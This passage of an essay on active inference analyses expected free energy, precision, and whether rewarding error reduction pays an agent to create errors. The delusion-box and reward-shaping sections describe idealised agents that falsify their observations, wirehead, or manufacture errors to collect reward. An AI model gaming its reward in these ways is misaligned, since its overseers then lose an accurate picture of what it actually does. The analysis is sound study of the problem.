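The entropy term gets the agent out of the dark room, but it rewards a spread of outcomes whether or not the agent learns anything from them. With flat preferences, and counting each picture as an outcome, the divergence is 1.61 for the dark room and 0.92 for both the corridor and the television. Once the agent knows the layout, the corridor's divergence rises to 1.61 while the television's stays at 0.92, so the agent ends up in front of the static. Schwartenbeck and colleagues describe agents visiting "new and informative states", but their formula does not require the states to be informative.

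Expected free energy avoids this by adding a term to the divergence. The divergence from preferred outcomes is usually called risk, and the added term, the average randomness of observations when the state is known, is called ambiguity. Their sum equals the expression given above. The television's ambiguity is 0.69, which cancels the reward for its variety.

### Is the curiosity term derived or added?

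The usual argument for expected free energy is that agents minimise free energy, so they can coherently expect to follow only plans that will minimise it in the future. Expected free energy is supposed to measure that future free energy. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, accept that agents should plan to minimise future free energy but argue that expected free energy is not the free energy of the future.

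Ordinary free energy has two parts that pull against each other. It goes down when the agent's beliefs explain the current observation well, and it goes up with the distance that those beliefs have moved from where they started. Changing one's mind is therefore a cost, which is worth paying if it explains something that has already happened. Millidge and colleagues carried this over to future observations and obtained a quantity they call the free energy of the future. It differs from expected free energy in one place:

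free energy of the future = E[ ln Q(s | o) − ln P̃(o, s) ]

expected free energy = E[ ln Q(s | π) − ln P̃(o, s) ]

P̃ is the agent's model of the future, biased towards what it prefers. The upper line uses the agent's beliefs after the observation, and the lower line uses its beliefs before it. Subtracting the lower line from the upper one leaves exactly the expected information gain. Expected free energy is therefore the free energy of the future minus expected information gain, and Millidge and colleagues conclude that its curiosity term is "present by construction".

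They also show that the free energy of the future, like ordinary free energy, is an upper bound on surprisal. Expected free energy normally lies below the expected surprisal, so an agent can lower it by learning something while its surprisal stays the same. For example, the corridor in the table's flat row has a surprisal of 1.61 under the agent's preferences and an expected free energy of 0.92.

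The subtraction is correct, but their stronger claim, that the free energy of the future "actively discourages" exploration, depends on where the preferences enter the model. They split the biased model P̃ one way for the free energy of the future and another way for the expected free energy. If we use the second split for both, and the agent's inference is exact, the information terms in the free energy of the future cancel, leaving only the preference cost, so the agent is indifferent to information. If we instead make the preferred observations the same in every state, the cost of changing beliefs remains and the agent avoids information. Neither version gives the agent a reason to look down the corridor, so the objection succeeds even without the stronger claim.

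Millidge and colleagues proposed a replacement, the free energy of the expected future, which is the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the one it desires. It contains the same information-gain term as expected free energy and becomes ordinary free energy once the observation has arrived, so one objective can serve for both perception and planning. But it also rewards states in which the agent is unsure what it will observe. Millidge and colleagues present this as an extra drive to explore. In this example, that reward makes the score identical to the 2013 one, so the agent goes back to the television.

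| Score of one visit, flat preferences | Dark room | Corridor, layout unknown | Corridor, layout known | Television |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected free energy | 1.61 | 0.92 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Free energy of the future, information terms cancel | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Free energy of the future, same preferences in every state | 1.61 | 2.30 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Free energy of the expected future | 1.61 | 0.92 | 1.61 | 0.92 |

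Of these four scores, only expected free energy leads the agent to the corridor rather than the television, but it is also the one whose derivation is in doubt.

Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley also signed the reply by Seth and colleagues, published the same year. The reply states that the exploratory terms "arise naturally" from the mathematics "instead of being bolted on ad hoc", and it cites *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* for the different forms that expected free energy can take. The two texts are hard to reconcile if the reply is about the standard form. They fit together better if the reply claims only that some reasonable objective for the future contains a curiosity term, as the replacement does. But then whether minimising long-term error makes an agent curious depends on which objective the agent has.

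### Attempts to close the gap

Friston's group also argues from physics. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces*, start from the fact that a living system persists and returns to a typical range of conditions after a disturbance. They treat the probabilities of those conditions as the system's preferences, and say one can then show that its most likely courses of action minimise expected free energy. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) likewise traces expected free energy to a version of the free-energy principle that deals with whole paths through time.

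*Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (Champion, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) examines how much such arguments establish. According to the paper, the physical derivation that Friston and others published in 2023 assumes that random fluctuations are vanishingly small and that the system senses its environment with almost no uncertainty. The ambiguity term is redundant under those conditions, and Friston and his colleagues keep it in applications so that the agent seeks out unambiguous situations. But a noisy television produces random observations, so the derivation does not cover it. This is the case where the ambiguity term matters most, because in the corridor example nothing else distinguishes the television from the corridor.

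Champion and colleagues also compared four versions of expected free energy that researchers often treat as equivalent. They found no rigorous justification for the version based on information gain. A justification exists for a version that measures risk over hidden states instead of observations, but the information-gain version cannot be derived from it. In the dark room example, suppose the agent likes all three places equally, whichever layout it is in. It cannot change the layout, so its uncertainty about the layout adds the same amount to the risk everywhere. Darkness is also completely unambiguous, because the agent sees the same thing in either layout. The justified version therefore gives the dark room and the corridor the same score, 1.10, and the agent has no reason to go and look.

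A different strategy is to put the curiosity into the agent's model. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, prove that an agent which minimises ordinary free energy will plan by expected free energy, with an added penalty for complexity, if its model includes epistemic priors. These are extra factors that make a plan more probable if it keeps several future states open, leads to clear observations or teaches the agent something. The proof brings planning under the same principle as perception, but Nuijten and colleagues say they constructed the priors to produce this result, and the priors depend on beliefs that the agent is still working out. They show that a free-energy minimiser can be curious if we give it a model that favours learning, but not that every free-energy minimiser must have such a model.

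Their experiments fit this reading. In one, an agent had to find a reward in one arm of a T-shaped maze, where a cue elsewhere showed which arm to choose. Over 200 episodes, the agent with epistemic priors always visited the cue and always found the reward. Two versions without them never visited the cue and succeeded 48% and 52% of the time, no better than chance. Nuijten and colleagues conclude that the priors are both necessary and sufficient for this kind of information-seeking. They are necessary within that family of planners, which otherwise can't anticipate that the cue will show where the reward is. An agent that works out what it would do after each possible cue, like the one that wanted the garden, would visit the cue without the priors, because doing so helps it get the reward. In a larger task, where the agent had to find a key and unlock a door, it saw what it needed as it moved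 around. The agent with the priors succeeded 89% of the time, but so did a version without them that had a separate correction to stop it from counting on lucky outcomes. The version with neither the priors nor the correction succeeded only 4% of the time.

Related work adds the same ingredient in different places. *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (2025) treats curiosity as an extra entropy term in the objective, and *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026) combines epistemic priors with a separate correction for planning. Both approaches help engineers build such agents, but their curiosity still depends on an added component.

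Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, took the formula as given and asked how well it works. He notes that the most widely accepted justification for expected free energy is still its intuitive appeal and its resemblance to ordinary free energy. But he shows that an agent using it approximates the best possible reward-seeking agent, because the information term stands in for the value of information. This may be the best defence available. An agent that cannot calculate the value of a piece of knowledge could do well by assuming that knowledge is generally worth something. Like people and the agent in the corridor, it would sometimes give up reward to learn useless facts.

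An agent that scores its plans by expected free energy will leave a dark room when there is enough to learn outside, but we cannot yet deduce from the minimisation of surprise that an agent has to score its plans that way. Whether animals do is an empirical question, and Seth and colleagues suggest that how agents escape from dark rooms could distinguish the rival formulas. On the numbers above, the television would be a sharper test, because several of the formulas predict that the agent will leave the dark room but differ on whether it will then keep watching the static.

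## Changing beliefs, confidence or input instead of the world

The replies to the dark-room objection assume that an agent with a prediction error will do something about its situation, such as leaving the room. But it could also get rid of the error without leaving. Suppose a thirsty woman predicts that she is drinking water, and her dry mouth contradicts the prediction. She can reduce the error in four ways, but only the first gives her any water. She can act on the world by finding a tap, revise the prediction and accept that she isn't drinking, lower the precision of the error by treating the signals from her mouth as unreliable, or alter the input, perhaps with a drug that makes her mouth feel wet.

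### Acting or revising

A temperature reading can be two degrees above a thermostat's setting or two degrees above a weather forecast. The error is the same, but the thermostat cools the room, while the forecaster changes the forecast. The error alone doesn't determine which response is right.

Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. Junker and colleagues explain that a belief ought to change when it does not match the world, whereas an unmet desire gives the agent a reason to change the world. On the Humean theory of motivation, nobody acts on beliefs alone. The woman drinks because she wants to quench her thirst and believes that water will quench it.

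Predictive processing in its original form has, in Klein's words, "no desires, no drives, no reward signals". Andy Clark accepts this and redescribes his desire for a glass of water as a prediction that he is drinking one now. The prediction is false, so it produces errors, which he removes by drinking. Sun and Firestone ask why he should not remove them by predicting that he won't drink, which may well be easier than finding water.

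A defender can reply that free energy rises as an agent's beliefs move further from where they started, so the woman does better to drink than to revise her prediction. This holds as long as her starting prediction stays fixed, but an agent that learns updates its starting prediction. Suppose she estimates how often she drinks when thirsty from a running count, which starts at an invented 99 times drinking and 1 time going without. Going without then has a surprisal of 6.64 bits. After ten more occasions without water it has 3.32 bits, and after 98 it has 1 bit, the same as drinking. By then she has no reason to go to the tap, whereas a real animal would be desperate for water.

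### Predictions that evidence cannot change

One remedy is to make some predictions immune to evidence. Sun and Firestone consider how specific such a prediction would have to be. "I won't die of thirst" is too vague, because it doesn't specify what the woman should do. "I drink water when I'm thirsty" is specific enough, and if she cannot revise it, she has to drink to make it come true. In the running count, this amounts to starting with much larger numbers. With 990,000 occasions of drinking and 10,000 of going without, another 98 occasions of going without leave the surprisal of going without at about 6.6 bits, so she is still motivated to drink.

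Now suppose someone tells her that the water is contaminated. She ought to stop drinking it at once, but if 98 dry occasions could not change her prediction, one warning will hardly change it.

*A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (Klein, 2021) turned this into a general objection, using the philosopher David Lewis's view that any values can go with any beliefs. As Junker and colleagues reconstruct the argument, the predictions that drive action must resist revision, or the agent would revise them instead of acting. But the agent must also be able to revise them when it learns that an action is no longer worth doing. Ordinary Bayesian updating cannot meet both requirements, because it would also count a long thirst without water as evidence against "I drink when I'm thirsty".

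The theorist could write the exceptions into the prediction: "I drink when I'm thirsty, unless the water is unsafe, or I'm fasting, or I'm on hunger strike". Sun and Firestone object that nobody is born knowing about religious fasts, so the exceptions have to come from experience, which wasn't supposed to change the prediction. They add that a prediction with enough exceptions describes what people do without explaining it. A Humean can explain the case more easily, because the woman can keep her beliefs about thirst and come to prefer bottled drinks.

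I think the defender has a good answer to the contaminated water.

The theory can avoid needing a list of exceptions by making the stubborn predictions few and general. If the woman firmly expects to stay healthy and has a model of how water affects her, the warning changes what she expects drinking to lead to, so she stops expecting to drink.

Fasting is harder to explain, because the person who fasts knows that water would do her good and still refuses it. The earlier reply by Van de Cruys and colleagues, that a hunger striker's ideals temporarily have the higher precision, is meant for such cases. They add that the agent's model includes expectations about when to act and when to update. On this view, no prediction has to be completely fixed.

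But this precision cannot be confidence in the usual sense. A hunger striker may think she will probably give in within a week, and still push the plate away today. The precision that makes her do so has to reflect how much the strike matters to her, which is what most people mean by the strength of a desire. *Beyond desire?* (Clark, 2020) recasts desires as webs of prior beliefs, and *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* (Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld, 2024) favours a reply based on the idea that the brain prioritises certain predictions. Neither explains why ideals outrank thirst in one person and not in another, unless the theory can also predict where the priority comes from. Preference predictive processing avoids Klein's dilemma because it already includes something very like desires.

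### How far it pays to ignore the senses

Lowering precision is a subtler escape, and the Gaussian formula for surprisal shows how much an agent can gain from it. One term in that formula, ½ ln(2π), is the same whatever the agent does. Without it, the cost is

F = ½ × (precision × error² − ln precision)

The table uses the forecaster's two-degree error from the first section. The last column gives the slope of F with respect to the error, which is how strongly F pushes the agent to reduce the error by acting.

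| Precision | F | F without the logarithm | Push to act (precision × error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.19 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 2.32 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

As in the first section, the cost falls and then rises again, and the logarithm is responsible. A forecaster who says that the temperature could be anything gives a low probability to every reading, including the one that occurs, and the logarithm charges for this vagueness. The best precision is 1 divided by the squared error, here 0.25. Without the logarithm, every further cut would pay, and the agent could bring its cost as close to zero as it liked by ignoring the thermometer. (Some researchers reward language models for their own confidence, which raises a similar question about what stops the model from simply becoming more confident.)

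Even with the logarithm, adjusting precision can weaken an agent's motive to act. An agent that always chooses the best precision has a loss of ½ + ln(error). Halving an error from 20 to 10 lowers its loss by 0.69, compared with 150 for an agent whose precision stays at 1. Both do better by acting, but the first has very little reason to act quickly.

The same formula also makes quiet places more attractive. It gives −1.80 for an error of 0.1 and −4.11 for an error of 0.01, and the value falls without limit as the error approaches zero, because the agent can become ever more confident about a world that always matches its predictions. A pure minimiser that can adjust its own precision therefore has a stronger reason to stay in the dark room than one that cannot, unless something limits its confidence.

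### Ignoring the senses in order to move

In active inference, an agent has to temporarily discount its senses to move. According to the theory, the brain predicts the sensations of a movement instead of sending commands to the muscles, and reflexes move the limb until those sensations arrive. But before the limb moves, the senses correctly indicate that it is still. If the agent trusts them, it will conclude that it is not moving, and the prediction that was supposed to start the movement disappears.

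Suppose an agent predicts that its hand is 10 centimetres to the right, with a precision of 1, while its senses place the hand at 0. Its belief is the average of the two, weighted by precision, and it carries that belief forward as its next prediction, again with a precision of 1. Until the muscles respond, the senses keep placing the hand at 0. If the senses have a precision of 4, the successive beliefs are 2, 0.4 and 0.08 centimetres, so the intention is gone almost at once. If they have a precision of 0.25, the beliefs are 8, 6.4 and 5.1 centimetres, which leaves the reflexes time to act.

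*The dysconnection hypothesis* (2016) compares an agent that cannot lower its sensory precision to people with Parkinson's disease, who have difficulty starting movements. Too little sensory precision would also impair movement. In the simulations in *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions* (Brown, Adams and colleagues, 2013), action follows the slope of free energy, so the strength of a reflex is proportional to precision times error. An agent whose senses had no precision would still intend to move its arm, but the arm would stay limp.

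The best evidence that people discount their senses in this way comes from touch. In the force-matching task, an experimenter presses on a volunteer, who then tries to reproduce the force. Volunteers who press directly on themselves use too much force, apparently because their own touch feels weaker, while those who press using a robot exaggerate less. An older explanation is that the brain predicts the results of its own movements and subtracts them. Brown and colleagues point out that the brain could not predict an experimenter's touches from its own motor commands, yet people feel these touches less strongly while they are moving and even up to 400 milliseconds before they start. A general fall in sensory precision would explain both the weaker touches and the force-matching results. But this explanation is inferred from what people report and how hard they press, and other mechanisms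 could dull sensation during movement.

People with schizophrenia show less of this attenuation and are more accurate than other volunteers in the force-matching task. This is useful evidence because illness or medication could easily explain worse performance but not better performance. When Brown and colleagues removed the attenuation from their simulated agent and raised the precision of its other beliefs to compensate, the agent could move again but formed false beliefs about what was causing its sensations. In these beliefs, something outside the agent was always working against it.

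### Delusions as misweighted precision

*The Computational Anatomy of Psychosis* (Adams, Stephan and colleagues, 2013) extended this idea to delusions, hallucinations, catatonia and abnormal eye movements, treating them all as results of one fault in how the brain represents precision. On the usual version of the theory, the brain gives sensory evidence too much precision compared with its prior beliefs. Trivial events then produce large prediction errors that feel meaningful, and the person adopts an extraordinary belief because it explains them.

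This describes how a delusion might start, but delusions by definition resist evidence, and weak prior beliefs should be easy to change. Lincoln, Romberg and colleagues (2026), in *A review and integration of models on delusion maintenance*, found 74 published accounts of why delusions persist, about a quarter of them Bayesian. Some of the Bayesian accounts propose that one process forms the belief and another consolidates it. Others propose that the brain gives too little weight to prior beliefs about simple sensations and compensates by giving too much to abstract beliefs, including the delusion.

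Researchers disagree about the direction of the fault. *A new predictive coding model for a more comprehensive account of delusions* describes the core problem as too much precision given to sensory input, while *Predictive coding and neurocomputational psychiatry*, a 2026 review, describes schizophrenia as too much precision given to prior beliefs. The data are also mixed. In *Individual differences in belief updating and phasic arousal*, people prone to psychosis held more firmly to their first beliefs, which suggests strong priors, but according to the same paper, earlier work on visual illusions suggests weak ones. *Bayesian accounts of perceptual decisions in the nonclinical continuum of psychosis* reports greater imprecision in both prior beliefs and sensory information. Faults at different levels of the brain's hierarchy could explain these results, but a theory that allows either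 fault at any level is difficult to refute.

The theory is also not very specific. According to *Computational psychiatry*, it is now hard to find a psychiatric condition that nobody has tried to explain by abnormal precision. *The promise of layer-specific neuroimaging for testing predictive coding theories of psychosis* attributes the models' lack of constraint to a shortage of direct physiological measurements.

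Lincoln and colleagues conclude that no account of why delusions persist has full empirical support. Many proposed factors correlate with delusions, but nobody has yet shown that correcting any of the proposed deficits strongly affects whether a delusion persists. They also ask why a fault in precision would produce one false belief and leave the person's other beliefs unaffected, and why a moment of insight does not end the delusion.

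If the precision accounts are right, a delusion differs from a dark room because the brain is combining evidence correctly with the wrong weights, not finding a way to keep errors small. Another recurring idea in the accounts that Lincoln and colleagues reviewed is closer to a degenerate optimum. It holds that finding an explanation for a confusing experience brings relief, which reinforces the belief. A false explanation would bring as much relief as a true one. Direct tests of this mechanism are scarce, and as Lincoln and colleagues note, it has to explain why people would accept isolation, lost work and distress for a little relief.

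### The delusion box

An agent can also falsify its observations instead of changing its beliefs or its confidence. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of agent would do this. They imagined a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's senses. At first the box passes every observation through unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it to turn any observation into any other.

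Ring and Orseau modelled their agents on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its history and chooses the action with the highest expected value. No computer could run AIXI, but they could use it to study what an agent would do if it made no mistakes. Their four agents differ in what they value.

The reinforcement-learning agent's reward arrives as part of its observations, so it programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1 for ever. Ring and Orseau calculate that it will do this at the latest when its probability that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward it expects without the box. This threshold is two-thirds for an agent that expects 0.5 and 91% for one that expects 0.9.

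The goal-seeking agent values reaching a goal, preferably soon, but it recognises the goal only by its observations. It therefore programs the box to show the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success. If the box can fake success in one step and real success takes five, a 1/16 probability that the box exists is enough to make it worth trying.

The prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, which makes it the closest of the four to a pure error minimiser. It learns about its environment by making mistakes, and it makes more of them when what it has to learn is more complex. Suppose it initially gave its true environment a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and gave all the environments with a box a combined probability of 2⁻²⁰. It would then make about 1,000 mistakes in learning exactly which environment it is in, but only about 20 in learning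 that it has a box. Long before it understands the world, it creates the equivalent of a dark room by programming the box to show something predictable, and it never sees the world again.

Friston's reply to the dark-room objection does not help here, because the box can show whatever the agent expects. In the previous section, the best plan for the agent that prefers a garden had a total surprise of 8.5 nats. With a delusion box, the same agent can stay in the dark room and look at pictures of the garden ten times, for a total of 6.9 nats. Adding a reward for information gain would only delay this until the agent had learned enough, because a programmed garden then scores exactly as well as a real one. People do something much milder when they avoid information they could have for free, and experiments have studied this directly.

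An agent could resist the box if its preferences concerned the state of the world rather than its observations. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends this remedy against wireheading (directly stimulating one's own reward signal). The agent would use its model of the environment to value outcomes, and in that model it is still in a dark room, whatever the screen shows. This works only if the model is accurate, but the same text argues that an agent with a bad model will fail in simpler ways anyway, such as picking up a pistol to dry its hair.

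Ring and Orseau also considered an environment that can rewrite the agent's own program, so that the agent can in effect die. The reinforcement-learning agent then behaves as if its only aim were to survive. It can fake its reward and still watch for danger, because the reward is only one part of what it observes. The prediction-seeking agent cannot watch for danger without making prediction errors, so it may well go on using the box.

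The knowledge-seeking agent is the exception, because it values observations by how many possible environments they rule out. The box shows only what the agent has told it to show, so its output rules out nothing about the world beyond it. Ring and Orseau conclude that the best possible agent of this kind would not use the box consistently, and that an agent still learning about its environment should behave similarly. They argue for this but do not prove it, and suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the most suitable kind of general artificial intelligence.

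That recommendation assumes that every environment is a deterministic program, so each unexpected observation eliminates some candidate programs. If the world contained a source of random noise, the agent would treat each new burst of static as evidence about a very complicated program, so it would avoid the delusion box but watch the noisy television.

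## Does rewarding error reduction pay an agent to create errors?

A town that pays its firefighters for every fire they put out gives them a reason to start some. An agent rewarded for reducing its prediction errors might have a similar reason to create them. A manufactured error is one that an agent creates or preserves to earn a reward for reducing it.

Whether an agent gains by creating errors and then reducing them depends on how the reward treats a rise in error, because the error has to rise before it can fall. The derivations and numbers below are original and unpublished unless the text names an author.

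### Charging for every rise

Let Eₜ be the agent's prediction error at step t, wherever it is and whatever it is looking at. The simplest rule rewards the signed fall:

rₜ = Eₜ − Eₜ₊₁

The reward at each step is the drop in error, so it is negative when the error rises. When we add up the rewards, all the errors between the first and the last cancel, and the total is the first error minus the last. An agent that raises its error from 0 to 3 and then brings it back to 0 gets a reward of −3 followed by +3, so it neither gains nor loses by creating the error.

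Most reinforcement-learning agents discount the future, which means that they multiply a reward by a factor g, slightly below 1, for each step they have to wait. The total then becomes

Σₜ gᵗ rₜ = E₀ − (1 − g) Σₜ gᵗ Eₜ₊₁

The agent cannot change its starting error E₀, so it can raise the total only by making the later errors small. It is therefore an error minimiser, and the dark-room problem applies to it again.

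Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proved the same result for bodily needs. They call the distance between an animal's internal state and its ideal state the "drive", and define reward as the fall in drive. Their proof covers paths that end at the ideal state, but the formula also holds for an agent that lives forever if its error stays within some limit. They add that the drive can be read as surprisal, with the ideal state being the one the organism is most likely to be in.

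The role of discounting has been explained with the example of a walker who has an hour to get from one point on a hill to another. If every moment counts equally, all routes have the same total of descents minus ascents. A walker who cares more about the near future will go straight to the bottom and stay there as long as possible. Similarly, without discounting, an animal would be indifferent between a safe path and one that threatened its survival if both ended in the same state.

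Suppose the error starts at 3 and g is 0.9. Going to 0 and staying there earns 3. Alternating between 0 and 3 earns 3 − 2.7 + 2.43 − …, which sums to 1.58. The formula gives the same total, because it subtracts a penalty of 1.42 for the repeated returns to 3.

This suits an animal regulating its temperature, but it is a poor account of curiosity. In the three-room example, an agent in room A has an error of 0. If it enters room C, where there is a sequence to learn, it loses 3 bits and then regains them half a bit at a time. With g at 0.9 the whole visit is worth −0.89, so the agent stays where it is. Because the rule uses only the current error, walking from the static in room B to the picture in room A earns 3 bits although the agent has learned nothing. Keramati and Gutkin describe rewards without a bodily regulatory system, such as the reward of novelty, as a key challenge for their theory.

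An agent of this kind will still raise its error on purpose if doing so prevents a larger error later. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which animals received daily injections of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared, because the animals learned to warm themselves when they noticed the cue. When the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, the animals' temperature rose above normal. The animals created a small error to prevent a larger one. This is ordinary planning rather than creating errors for reward, since they gained nothing from the small error itself.

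### Counting only the falls

Now suppose that the agent earns a reward when its error falls and loses nothing when it rises. Each cycle from 3 down to 0 and back up to 3 earns 3. If the rule rewards the size of the change in either direction, each cycle earns 6. Without discounting, the total reward grows without limit as the agent repeats the cycle.

| Rule for each step (g = 0.9, error starts at 3) | Fall to 0 and stay | Alternate between 0 and 3 | Stay at 3 |
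|---|---|---|---|
| Signed fall | 3 | 1.58 | 0 |
| Falls only | 3 | 15.79 | 0 |
| Size of the change, up or down | 3 | 30 | 0 |

Under the second and third rules, the agent gets the most reward by continuing to create errors. A penalty for each move would not help much unless it were large. Under the second rule, the cycle still yields a net reward until the penalty exceeds 1.42 per move, nearly half the reward for a complete fall.

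An engineer could easily arrive at such a rule without intending this behaviour. Negative rewards can look pointless in a system meant to encourage learning, so the engineer might remove them. A rise in error may also mean that the agent is forgetting something, which is a reason to send it back to practise. Even if the engineer writes the signed rule correctly, they might apply it separately within each training episode. An agent that can influence the error at the start of the next episode is then never penalised for the rise between episodes.

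### The bicycle that rode in circles

The same problem can arise without prediction error. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the program for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. If the goal is far away, a lap of radius 20 metres takes the bicycle about 40 metres closer and then 40 metres back, and the program was rewarded for the first half. This is the falls-only rule, with distance to the goal in place of prediction error.

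Adding rewards to guide a learner towards a goal is called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when it is safe. Give every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add a shaping reward for moving from s to s′ of

F(s, s′) = g Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that this never changes which behaviour is best for the original task. They also proved that any other kind of added reward can make the wrong behaviour best, unless we assume more about the task.

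Klassen (2016) illustrates this in a lecture on the paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, using a row of positions that leads to a goal worth 100. Every move has a reward of −1, and there is no discounting. If each move toward the goal earns a bonus of 3, a step forward gains 2 and a step back loses only 1. An agent that keeps stepping forward and back therefore gains 1 per round trip, and can eventually collect more than the goal is worth without ever reaching it. If the positions are instead given potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the bonus is the change in potential, a step back loses 4 and a round trip loses 2, the same as with no bonus.

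To apply the theorem to prediction error, let the potential be minus the error. The safe reward is then Eₜ − gEₜ₊₁, and its discounted total is E₀ whatever the agent does. All three courses in the table therefore earn 3. This way of rewarding error reduction never encourages an agent to create errors, but it also gives an agent with no other reward no reason to prefer one course of action to another.

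The signed fall differs from this neutral reward by one small term:

Eₜ − Eₜ₊₁ = (Eₜ − gEₜ₊₁) − (1 − g)Eₜ₊₁

The second part is a plain penalty on the next error. When g is 0.9, the agent loses reward equal to a tenth of that error at every step, which is the only reason it goes to the dark room.

The theorem is about which behaviour is best in the end, but shaping can still affect how an agent behaves while it learns. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that a common kind of learner makes the same updates whether it receives the shaping rewards or starts with the potentials added to its estimates of how good each action is. So for our agent, the neutral reward amounts to an initial guess that low-error places are good. The agent may act on this guess for a while, but without any other reward it will gradually learn that the guess was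 wrong.

A bonus that is never subtracted later can also distort a signed rule. Keramati and Gutkin add a constant T to the reward for very palatable food, on top of the fall in hunger. If drive is the squared distance from the ideal state, and each portion moves the body by K, adding T is equivalent to raising the ideal by T/(2K). Their simulated animal, which started hungry, stopped at the ideal level on ordinary food but went past it on palatable food with the same calories. If it could also burn off the food whenever it liked, it would collect T again with every extra portion, so here too the agent would be restoring a need in order to satisfy it.

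### Measuring the improvement on the same data

The rules so far compare the error in one place with the error in the next. Schmidhuber's theory of compression progress instead compares two models on the same data. If L(m, D) is the number of bits that model m needs to encode the data D, the reward for changing the old model into a new one is

L(old, D) − L(new, D)

D is everything the agent has observed so far. For the reasons given in the first section, the agent gets no reward for static or darkness. It now gets none for walking from the static to the dark room either, because the walk doesn't shorten the earlier data. The agent has to learn something to be rewarded.

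But the agent may be able to choose when it learns. Suppose that a screen shows a regular pattern, that the agent needs 1 bit for each picture until it adopts the rule behind the pattern, and that the rule takes 10 bits to store. Adopting the rule after n pictures saves n − 10 bits, and later pictures add no savings because the agent already predicts them. The agent earns 1 bit if it adopts the rule at the 11th picture, but 90 if it waits until the 100th. Discounting later rewards limits the delay but doesn't remove it. With a discount factor g of 0.9, the best time to adopt the rule is around the 20th picture, and with g at 0.99 it is around the 110th. Until then, the agent preserves its errors because they will increase its reward when it adopts the rule.

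Schmidhuber's design makes it harder for an agent to earn reward by creating errors, because the part that learns is separate from the part that chooses actions and is always trained to improve. But the part that chooses actions still controls what the agent sees and in what order. Suppose a machine scrambles a simple message with a 128-digit key, prints the result as a million digits, each 0 or 1, and then shows the key. The digits look random to an observer who can't break the code, and storing them takes a million bits until the observer has the key, which reduces that to little more than 128. An agent that looked at the key first would predict every digit and earn almost no reward, so it should look at the key last, then repeat this with another key.

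A questioner raised this objection in 2009, when Schmidhuber proposed compression progress at a conference as a goal for artificial intelligence. *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) gives two caveats to the principle. One concerns pseudorandom data, which look random but are produced by a short program. The theory is vulnerable to such data because Schmidhuber meant it for observers with limited computing power. An observer with unlimited power could try every possible key to the data and would gain nothing from being shown the right one.

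An agent could also collect endless reward by forgetting. Suppose its memory has room for only one of two songs, and learning either song shortens that song's encoding by 25 bits. If the agent measures progress only on the song it is currently hearing, it can alternate between them and be rewarded for 25 bits of progress each time. Schmidhuber's full measure prevents this because learning the second song makes the first one's encoding 25 bits longer again, and the two changes cancel. But checking every new model against everything the agent has ever observed becomes slower as the history grows. If an engineer saves time by checking only recent data, the reward again counts falls in error but misses the rises caused by forgetting.

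Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, now treat interestingness as a way of guessing where future progress will come from. This is sensible for an agent that has to choose what to study, but it doesn't solve the problem of the key machine. If past progress is evidence of future progress, an agent that has learned something from each of the machine's last hundred uses has good reason to expect to learn more by using it again.

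Creating things to learn from is not in itself a fault. Schmidhuber defines curiosity as a desire to "create or discover" data with regularities in them, and he wants the theory to cover artists as well as scientists. Composers write tunes that nobody could have predicted, and children often make problems for themselves in play. The key machine seems wrong because the agent learns nothing it could use anywhere else, and the number of bits saved does not measure whether learning is useful elsewhere.

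### A limit on what there is to learn

Information gain does better against such tricks, at least for an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule and never forgets. As *Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* shows, for such a learner the expected divergence between its beliefs after and before an observation equals the expected fall in the entropy of its beliefs. These falls add up. Over any number of observations,

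expected total information gain = entropy of the prior − expected entropy of the final beliefs

Entropy over a list of possibilities cannot be negative, so the expected total cannot exceed the entropy of the prior, which is how uncertain the agent was at the start.

If an agent gives one theory a probability of 0.9 and its only rival 0.1, the entropy of its beliefs is 0.47 bits. The agent gains 0.15 bits if it learns that the favoured theory is true and 3.32 bits if it learns that the rival is. The average gain, weighted by the agent's own probabilities, is 0.47 bits. The agent may gain more than this if it is badly wrong, but it cannot expect to, and it cannot raise that expectation by planning to create confusion.

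When the agent is uncertain about a continuous quantity, such as the bias of a coin, its total reward has no limit, but the reward for each observation still shrinks. An agent that begins with no idea of the bias gains about 0.28 bits from the first toss and about 0.007 from the hundredth. A million tosses would give it about 9.4 bits in total, while an agent rewarded for surprisal could collect up to a million.

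*VIME* (2016) uses information gain of this kind as an intrinsic reward for artificial agents, summed over the steps of a trajectory. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also defines the reward as information about the environment's unknown rules, to separate the agent's ignorance from noise.

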